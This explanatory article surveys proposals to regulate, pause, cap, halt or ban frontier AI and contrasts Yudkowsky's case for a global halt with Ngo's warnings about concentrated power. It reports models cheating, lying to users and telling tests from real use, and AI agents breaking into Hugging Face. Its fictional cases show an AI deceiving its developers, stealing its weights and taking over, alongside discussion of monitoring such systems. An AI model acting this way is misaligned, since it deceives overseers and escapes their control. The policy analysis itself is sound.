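# Halting, pausing or regulating frontier AI, and how the arguments of Yudkowsky and Ngo differ

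## What does it mean to pause, cap, ban or regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of those companies' own leaders have argued over whether development should continue under rules, slow down or stop. Much of the argument is between people who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo.

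Yudkowsky is an American researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. With Nate Soares he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ngo worked on alignment at DeepMind and then on governance at OpenAI, and is now an independent researcher, according to MATS's profile *Richard Ngo*. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo about his analysis of AI risk and his conversations with Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is.

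### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In the first stage, pre-training, developers spend weeks or months feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

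Training a frontier model takes many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI work, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, one H100 would take about 250 years to train DeepSeek-R1. A thousand would take about three months, and the largest developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

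A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a cluster of just a few, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper. Many proposals therefore target training, because inspectors are far more likely to find a hall of 100,000 chips than every small cluster that might hold a copy of the model. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to make, and contrasts both with software, which crosses borders at almost no cost.

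### Why some researchers fear losing control

The fear is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Scher and his co-authors, who work at MIRI, base their case on how models are trained. Developers set up the process that produces a model's weights, but they cannot tell from the weights why the model made a choice or how it will act in a new situation. So they have no direct way to give it a particular goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and some already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. If a far more capable system had similar faults, it could take power from humanity permanently, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. People can correct a faulty chatbot, but they could not correct a system that had taken power from them.

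Speed makes this worse, because once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His forecast for the full automation of AI research runs from several months to several years, a wide range for planning policy.

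This is a prediction about future systems based on the faults of present ones, and researchers disagree widely about how much weight to give it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Nora Belrose, a researcher who took part in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, thought developers' success in making language models behave showed that alignment was going fairly well. Others answered that a model might behave only while people have power over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, found that systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes such findings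 less reliable. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an OpenAI test.

### Six kinds of policy

The words for stopping or slowing AI have no settled meanings. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing the 2023 debate, reported that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by "pause".

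Regulation lets training continue but attaches duties to it, such as safety tests, reports to a government office or a licence. Lawmakers often apply these duties only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training compute. Training above the threshold is still allowed. Regulation can be strict. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. Most risk management was still voluntary at the end of 2025. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

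Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models without stopping development. A company can do it alone, by delaying a training run, or states can agree to do it.

A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models, and it ends on a set date or when some condition is met. Astral Codex Ten described several versions. Developers could stop for six months, stop until a working regulator exists, or wait until just before the dangerous stage and then stop for as long as their lead time allows. Lead time is how many months one developer or country is ahead of the next. A selective pause binds only some developers or countries.

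A compute cap forbids training that uses more than a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft also sets a compute threshold of 10²² FLOP, and developers training between the threshold and the cap would need approval and have to accept monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times as much compute as the cap allows. People could keep using existing models like it, but nobody could train another at that scale.

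A halt is a stop with no planned end date, lifted only if safety is shown. Scher and his co-authors want a halt that could last decades, and they would enforce it mainly through the compute cap.

A ban outlaws systems based on what they can do, regardless of the computing power behind them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term widely enough to include a system that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Courts would have to decide whether a system meets that definition, which is harder than counting computing operations.

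| Policy | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Training or release without the required tests, reports or licence | Developers above a compute threshold, or all who sell in a market | No planned end; lawmakers can amend it | A regulator and the courts |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; stronger models come later | Companies that volunteer, or states that sign an agreement | When participants think safety work has caught up, or when one of them defects | The companies themselves, or governments |
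| Pause | Training models beyond a stated level | All developers, or only some in a selective pause | On a date or when a condition holds | Companies by agreement, or governments |
| Compute cap | Training above a set number of FLOP | Anyone with enough chips in the countries that adopt it | When governments raise or remove the cap | Governments, by tracking and monitoring chips |
| Halt | Training more capable models, and often research towards them | Every country, if it is to work | Only after a showing of safety | A coalition of states |
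| Ban | Building or using a defined kind of system | Everyone under the law or treaty | Never, unless lawmakers repeal it or wrote in a condition | Governments, with criminal penalties |

Real proposals combine these approaches. A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place, and regulate it from then on. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that staff at leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled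 Congress.

Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI would take largely the same monitoring as halting it, because a government must still be able to see who is training what. He limits this claim to governments that want high assurance. A government content with liability law, or with companies' reports about themselves, could do without most of that monitoring.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

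The first of these demands to reach a wide public was for a pause. In March 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, for six months or longer. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check.

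Fortune (2023) at first counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists. The total later passed 31,000. Some early names were false because people added others to the list before the institute had a proper check in place. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff said they were not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale. They suggested using training compute to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". They also said six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

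The six-month pause was also too short for many who shared the institute's fears. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that same week that the letter asked for too little, and the organiser of the 2023 debate could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that companies probably needed about six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would change little for them.

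No company paused, and a year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, conceded that companies had if anything sped up. He also listed what governments had done in the meantime: President Biden signed an executive order telling developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since work on the EU law began well before it. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) more modestly credited the letter with a debate that deepened public unease and made it normal to voice serious fears about AI.

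The Future of Life Institute published its next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition has no six-month limit. It would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

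The coalition was much broader than in 2023. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The number of signatures is uncertain, since the statement's own site shows 71,390 and the institute's page of open letters shows 134,015. In a US poll released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show that, because someone can reject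 unregulated development and still want the country to build superintelligence first.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Under the definitions above, it comes closest to a halt on one kind of system, since it has conditions for lifting but no end date. The 2023 signers wanted to stop the training of every model stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The 2025 signers wanted a halt that would last until there was consensus, but it would leave developers free to train models much stronger than GPT-4 as long as they were not developing superintelligence.

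That freedom raises a practical problem, because nobody knows beforehand how large a training run would produce something dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore used a deliberately low compute cap in their November 2025 proposal for how such a prohibition could work.

Calls for both milder and stricter limits on AI grew during 2026. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter on pacing, and in September NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported the same message from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Later that month, at the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Aguirre reported that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The Future of Life Institute wanted stronger measures. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urged governments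 to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately, and to invest in the hardware checks that a future deal between the United States and China would need. President Trump, also speaking at the General Assembly, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

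## Why does Yudkowsky hold that only a worldwide halt is enough?

Yudkowsky thinks that regulation, pacing and short pauses are all too weak to prevent a catastrophe. In March 2023 he declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause, though he considered the pause better than nothing, and explained why in an article for TIME. He and Soares made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 with a large online supplement. Their main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They do not say when somebody will be able to build one.

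The argument has five premises:

1. Current training methods do not let developers control what an AI system ends up wanting.
2. A superintelligence that wanted the wrong things would kill everyone.
3. Nobody could correct the first serious failure, because nobody would survive it.
4. If development continues, companies will be able to build superintelligence before researchers have solved alignment.
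5. It makes no difference who builds it.

If all five are true, every country has to stop the work that leads to superintelligence until the science is far better.

### What supports the premises

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to mean only that a system reliably acts towards something. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book for the national security publication Lawfare, gives their example of Stockfish, a chess program that protects its pieces and lays traps, and so behaves as if it wants to win. Training rewards success, and systems that pursue goals succeed more often, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce systems with goals. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour during training, so rewarding that behaviour does not determine which goal the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution,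 which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander retells the book's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. While Mink is weak, it tells its developers that it wants good chats with people, because that answer keeps the developers happy. Once it is superintelligent, it kills the humans and talks to artificial conversation partners, which it prefers.

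As the story suggests, a superintelligence could have reasons to kill people without hating them. It would have other uses for the matter and energy they depend on, and they might build a rival AI that threatened it. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure it would win a conflict, because it could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody has yet invented. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that it would not stay confined to computers for long, because some laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them.

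Engineers normally learn from failures, but the AI failure they could learn most from would kill them. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger (2025), who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, argues that tests on weaker systems are a poor substitute. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Testing the general's loyalty while the general has too few soldiers for a coup reveals little about what he will do when he has enough.

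Yudkowsky's argument that time will run out is looser. He noted in 2023 that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had then, and guessed by analogy that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long. He did not base this guess on the state of alignment research. AI companies hope to go faster by having AI systems do much of that research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust, and that people could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones.

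The last premise follows from the others. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful company or an elected government that builds one will be no more able to control it than a reckless company or a dictator would be.

### Why smaller measures would fail

A six-month pause fails because of premise 4. If alignment takes decades to solve, companies would resume training with the problem almost as far from solved as before.

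Premises 1 and 5 rule out relying on the safest companies, because even the safest company has no method of control and its restraint would not bind the others. Yudkowsky wrote that many AI researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because they thought others would continue if they quit, which is a coordination failure. He and Soares conclude in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, part of the book's supplement, that governments must take the decision away from the companies.

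A national ban also fails because of premise 5. A superintelligence built abroad would kill people in the country with the ban too, and developers could move to a country without one. Yudkowsky accepts that the United States might go first, but only as a step towards a worldwide agreement, and only if China could see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the proposal, favored by some people who accept all this, that governments ban private work and build superintelligence together in one careful laboratory. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares such a laboratory to an international team of alchemists, who could no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist could. On this view, a joint project might remove the race between countries but would still lack a method for building superintelligence safely.

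### What Yudkowsky demanded in 2023

In TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips and track every AI chip sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for training and gradually lower the cap, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. No government or military would be exempt. He said he might allow one exception, for AI trained only on biology problems and never on internet text, but he would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

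The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to make large training runs less likely, and should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war.

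In notes added on 30 and 31 March, after some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, Yudkowsky said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a coalition should be ready to bomb the site with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said the coalition should announce this well in advance, because he thought unclear threats had helped start both world wars. He also argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose a treaty should be honest about the harm it might cause.

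Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that threatened to bomb outsiders would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The threat mattered to him because it meant not every country had to join. He wrote that a plan that needed every government's consent would be impossible, but that a group of nuclear powers could enforce this one even if Russia stayed out. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

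### What the book adds

The biggest addition in 2025 is that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban research that produces better algorithms. In TIME, Yudkowsky had proposed lowering the compute cap as algorithms improved. *Why a research ban?* explains that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train today's language models on specialised chips. If another breakthrough let people train dangerous systems on consumer hardware, governments would have to police ordinary computers, and the halt would fail sooner.

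They admit that some researchers would break such a law. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* they guess that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve the best algorithms, and that most of them would not risk prison. They describe the measures on that page as first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative. MIRI's later proposal for an international agreement fills in many of the details.

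The supplement is also milder than the TIME article in one respect. Yudkowsky had wanted every large cluster shut down, but he and Soares now suggest that people could keep some chips running existing models such as ChatGPT, as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Individuals without a licence would face a tight limit, which Alexander says the book puts at perhaps fewer than ten advanced chips.

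*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* still includes force in the plan, but now presents it as ordinary arms control. It calls military action a last resort and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Its outlook is less bleak than Yudkowsky's was in 2023. It describes stopping the race as realistic if world leaders come to believe that superintelligence would kill them and their families. Alexander wanted to hear more about how leaders would come to believe that. He never doubted that major powers could enforce a ban once they all wanted one, since they have done so with nuclear weapons.

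### What would justify lifting a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to last forever, and don't think it could. Algorithms would probably still improve slowly, or somebody would eventually get around the ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that humanity needs an "off-ramp". They note that governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and think that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

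In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky asks only for "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful system will not kill everyone before work restarts. This standard is lower than critics sometimes suppose, since it requires neither proof nor an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks nobody could have such cause under present conditions. In TIME he wrote that success would take new scientific insights, and probably systems of a different kind.

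One suggestion for getting those insights is to make people smarter. Biotechnology is advancing too, and *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* says that more intelligent humans could never compete with a superintelligence but might work out how to build one safely. Enhancement could give a small group great power. *Why would making humans smarter help?* concedes that a power grab is a reasonable fear, and proposes starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

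This leaves it unclear when a halt would end, so a government that joined would be agreeing to stop for a period that nobody can estimate. The book names a standard and a possible group of researchers, but a treaty would also have to settle what counts as evidence and who judges it. Alexander also found the book's account of how to use the decades short on detail.

### MacAskill's objection

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on X in September 2025. He thinks an AI takeover is a serious danger but not a near certainty. In an exchange under Bensinger's reply, he described the risk as between 1% and 40% and said he had put his own estimate at 1–10%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

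MacAskill objects that the case for a halt requires confidence close to Yudkowsky's. Researchers could use each generation of AI to help align the next. Companies could monitor and restrict AI systems they do not trust, or even make deals with them, and governments could slow the most dangerous stage. A halt lasting decades is the only worthwhile policy if all these measures together would hardly reduce the risk, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that. He prefers an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many measures that each help a little.

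Bensinger replied that MacAskill also needed to be confident to justify his optimism. On his reading of the review, things would go well only if alignment was easy enough to solve with AI help, progress was slow enough, the careful companies made no serious mistakes, the less careful ones behaved or were stopped, and whoever ended up with superintelligence used it wisely. He thought it hard to be more than 90% sure that all these conditions would hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and nobody would put their family on a plane with that chance of crashing.

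MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him. He does not want a race, he supports government monitoring of computing power, and he wants the world to be able to slow AI down later. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident in his reading. MacAskill also pointed out that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that someone could believe both that the risk was 10% and that only a global moratorium could reduce it, but that he knew of nobody who did.

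MacAskill is right about that. The plane comparison shows that going ahead may be reckless, but it does not show that every smaller measure would fail, which the book's conclusion requires. *IABIED Book Review* also treats the book's policy as conditional on alignment being very hard.

Bensinger defends the stronger claim directly. He expects humans and AI systems weaker than humans to make almost no real progress on alignment if companies race ahead. He thinks an AI assistant would be stumped, confidently wrong, or clever enough to see that helping was against its interests. Progress in other fields does not settle this forecast. AI has proved major theorems, but a computer can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable check for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

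MacAskill also thinks campaigning for a halt can do harm. It could draw effort away from easier gains, make people give up, or encourage governments to centralise AI development so tightly that a human could seize power with it. He described talking to a potential donor who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety but dismissed the subject because he equated it with stopping AI. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was a large part of the reason, though one donor is weak evidence of a general effect. Bensinger answered that proposals become unlikely partly because people call them unlikely.

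MacAskill also worries that stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up, leaving more competitors in the race if work resumed. This is a strong objection to a selective pause, but a weaker one to the halt Yudkowsky wants, which would also stop the followers unless they cheated.

### Three unsettled questions

Kraus found the book vivid but its argument unproven, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

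Yudkowsky and Ngo debated how hard alignment is in 2021. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, whose faults may show only after launch, and to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow faster than operators can respond. They also compare it to computer security, where an adversary searches for every gap. Kraus thinks such comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Nuclear weapons, for instance, grew out of deadly explosives, while AI has so far grown mostly out of fairly harmless chatbots. Natural selection also differs from AI development because it had no engineer to stop the process, run tests and make changes.

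Bensinger says the case does not depend on the analogy with evolution. He argues that training leaves a model with many conflicting drives. Developers patch the bad behaviour they notice without understanding its cause, and it returns in new conditions, such as when a user switches to Portuguese. Such failures show that current fixes are shallow, but not that better ones are decades away.

Kraus considers whether a misaligned AI would succeed by examining the book's story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. He sees a possible defence at almost every step. Companies could protect the weights better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could watch Sable's messages for signs of a plot. Even a superintelligence might need slow experiments to invent new weapons, and other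 AI systems might oppose it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who liked the book but finds it overconfident, replied to a similar criticism in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that blocking one of Sable's routes would not make people safe, because Sable tries many at once and expects some to fail. He also expects people to put AI in charge of important things even if no AI plots to bring this about. The defences Kraus lists could still lower the risk, but most work only if companies and laboratories adopt them in time.

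The third uncertainty is how the world will change before superintelligence arrives. In the book's story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do hardly any safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus called this implausible. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, which allows a comparison between the story and real events. By then investigators had traced the break-in at Hugging Face to AI agents, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown. People were more alert than in the story, but companies were still training stronger models.

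Kraus also doubts that there will be a sharp divide between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to take over. He thinks that without a sudden jump, researchers could keep improving their methods one generation at a time. Bensinger and Mowshowitz deny that the argument needs a jump, since even if a general gains only one soldier a day, there is still a first day on which his coup would succeed. The value of gradual progress depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems would still hold on that day. If most of it would, gradual progress makes alignment much easier and weakens the case for a halt. Studying weak systems for longer would help much less if the lessons failed just when a system became able to take over.

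### Would a 10% risk support the same policy?

A 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people means 830 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kraus ends his review by saying that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. In response to a reviewer who put the risk at 10–20%, Mowshowitz wrote that at those odds he would favour not building superintelligence for a while, if that were possible.

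Alexander argues for caution about this kind of arithmetic because people warn of many disasters, from collapsing fertility to dying insects, and it is hard to be more than 90% sure that any one warning is wrong. If governments had overturned everything for each warning, they would have done great harm, as some did when they forcibly sterilised millions of people out of fear of overpopulation. Waiting for certainty can also be disastrous, as it was with COVID in early 2020. Alexander puts the chance of disaster from AI below 25%. He thinks AI deserves more concern than most such warnings, but he supports incremental steps such as making companies more transparent.

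The right policy depends on both the size of the risk and how much of it milder measures would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10%, and that milder measures would cut it to 5% and a halt to 1%. The halt then lowers the risk by four percentage points more than the milder measures, but a 4% chance that enforcing it would cause an equally deadly war would cancel that gain. If the risk is instead 95%, and milder measures would cut it only to 90% but a halt would cut it to 10%, the halt lowers it by 80 points more, and the same chance of war hardly matters. A real nuclear war would probably kill fewer people than extinction, so some risk of one might be worth taking even in the first case. But Yudkowsky's willingness to rank a training run as a greater danger than a nuclear exchange makes far more sense at his odds than at MacAskill's.

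A lower risk would also make the treaty harder to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares expect states to comply because no leader wants to die. They concede that if AI offered a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try it. A 10% chance of killing everyone is not very different. The coalition would have to threaten outsiders more often, although the smaller danger would justify less force.

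A 10% risk therefore supports much of what Yudkowsky wants, such as tracking chips, monitoring large training runs and preparing to stop. It could also support a voluntary halt by the major powers. It gives much weaker support to bombing a nuclear power's data centre. Bensinger told another critic of his post that MIRI cared far more about agreement on monitoring, and on whether a halt would be good in principle, than about whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher.

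## What does Ngo argue about power, and what follows for a halt?

Tracking every AI chip and punishing forbidden research would give whoever did it a great deal of power. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask whether these measures would be enough to stop superintelligence. Ngo writes about how people gain such power, how others react to them, and what happens if the wrong person ends up with it.

### Why Ngo expects resistance

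In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) makes three claims about the "AI safety community", meaning the researchers, campaigners and funders who try to prevent disasters from AI.

Ngo begins by calling the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who worry about AI risk, and tries to keep some research and model weights secret. Ngo does not call this wrong, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thinks the community goes further than most advocacy groups, because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short, and doubt that the rest of the world will act in time.

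Ngo also argues that the world resists people who gather power. Outsiders cannot check anyone's motives, and people who want power for selfish reasons also offer good arguments. So the public often judges a policy by who gains power from it, even if the case for it is sound. He cites attacks on billionaire philanthropy and on companies that keep their models private as examples.

He also expects that as more people realise that control over AI is an important kind of power, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will compete for it. A plan that requires its authors to win such struggles will then be harder to carry out.

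Ngo supports these claims with examples but no measurements. When a reader suggested that the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society might seek just as much power, Ngo replied that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily.

Ngo advises the community to do more work that outsiders can accept as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also wants it to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI.

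Ngo later added a warning he thought might matter most in practice. Someone who believes it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well needs a plan that works even when other people are unreasonable, so they try to control those people. The others push back and the plan goes badly. The planner then worries more and seeks more control, which provokes more resistance. Ngo thinks nobody should take on that job, except perhaps the US president, and that everyone else should make contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

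Ngo has applied this argument to MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. He wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking, because they would let AI safety people decide which models to allow, and that MIRI supports some of the strongest such proposals. Critics answered that people don't become powerful by asking the US government to act. That is a fair point about MIRI, which would not run the halt it proposes, but the worry about concentrated power remains because the governments that would run it are already the most powerful organisations in the world.

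### What a successful movement can get wrong

Ngo (2025), *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, is the transcript of a talk to effective altruists before the 2024 US election. Ngo argues that the AI safety movement can do as much harm as good when it uses its influence to shape law, whereas a company founder who fails loses a company. His main example is environmentalism. He claims that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that environmental law became the biggest obstacle to building clean energy in America. He also blames environmentalists for holding back golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A.

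He then lists ways in which AI safety could do similar damage:

- The movement could end up greatly speeding up AI development.
- Restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could slow research into how models work inside.
- Badly written rules could stop companies from using safety techniques.
- Centralised power over AI could set the stage for an AI takeover.

Ngo called these slides deliberately provocative and told the audience to take them at about 80% strength. The claim about climate change may be too strong even then, since oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it, as Noosphere89, a commenter on the talk, pointed out. Ngo also blames regulation for Europe's slow growth, but one reader calculated that population growth explained most of the gap with the United States, while another cited studies that found a real difference in productivity.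 The examples support Ngo's warning that a well-meaning movement can do serious harm, but they don't establish that regulation usually does.

The second half of the talk describes two fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which a small group of terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon, so they want central control. Others fear that a few officials, companies or countries will control AI and through it everyone else, so they want AI spread widely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which limiting frontier models to governments and trusted parties reduces some risks but makes concentrated power more likely.

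Ngo thinks both sides have a point, though he worries more about concentrated power. He compares the task to writing the US Constitution, which was meant to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He argues that the more important AI becomes, the stronger the checks and balances on its regulators must be. An agency that can simply veto the release of AI systems would have too few checks on its power.

People can also use the argument against concentrated power to gain power themselves. In the talk, Ngo presented Elon Musk as someone who wanted to decentralise AI. After readers objected, he wrote that it would be more accurate to say such people favour decentralisation until they can centralise power in their own hands, though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical about Musk.

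Near the end of the talk, Ngo said that people in AI governance think "our options are to stop or to not stop", because no existing tool is strong enough to govern AI. He agreed that existing tools are too weak, but hoped that governments could use AI to govern better, for instance by having it give a neutral opinion in a political conflict. He did not yet know what this would look like. He compared the AI safety community to first responders, who are essential in an emergency but would do the whole job badly if they tried to do it themselves.

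### Ngo's sketch of AI governance

Ngo has also briefly outlined how he would like AI governance to go. He wants the US government to be able to control the most advanced AI systems without strongly concentrating power. It might, for example, place observers inside the major AI companies to report to a central regulator. That regulator should have neither a strong incentive nor much ability to use its power against political opponents. Ngo expects this to require giving elected officials more information, so they can notice and object to misconduct by the executive branch.

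Abroad, Ngo wants the United States and China to recognise together that AI will worsen conflicts inside each country more than it will help either defeat the other. He also wants them to recognise that it will strengthen rogue states, which could threaten a superpower with weapons that AI helped design. The two governments would then see their contest as a "race to stay standing" instead of a race for world domination. Their regulators would keep channels open for quick and detailed cooperation, including on how to make other countries behave well.

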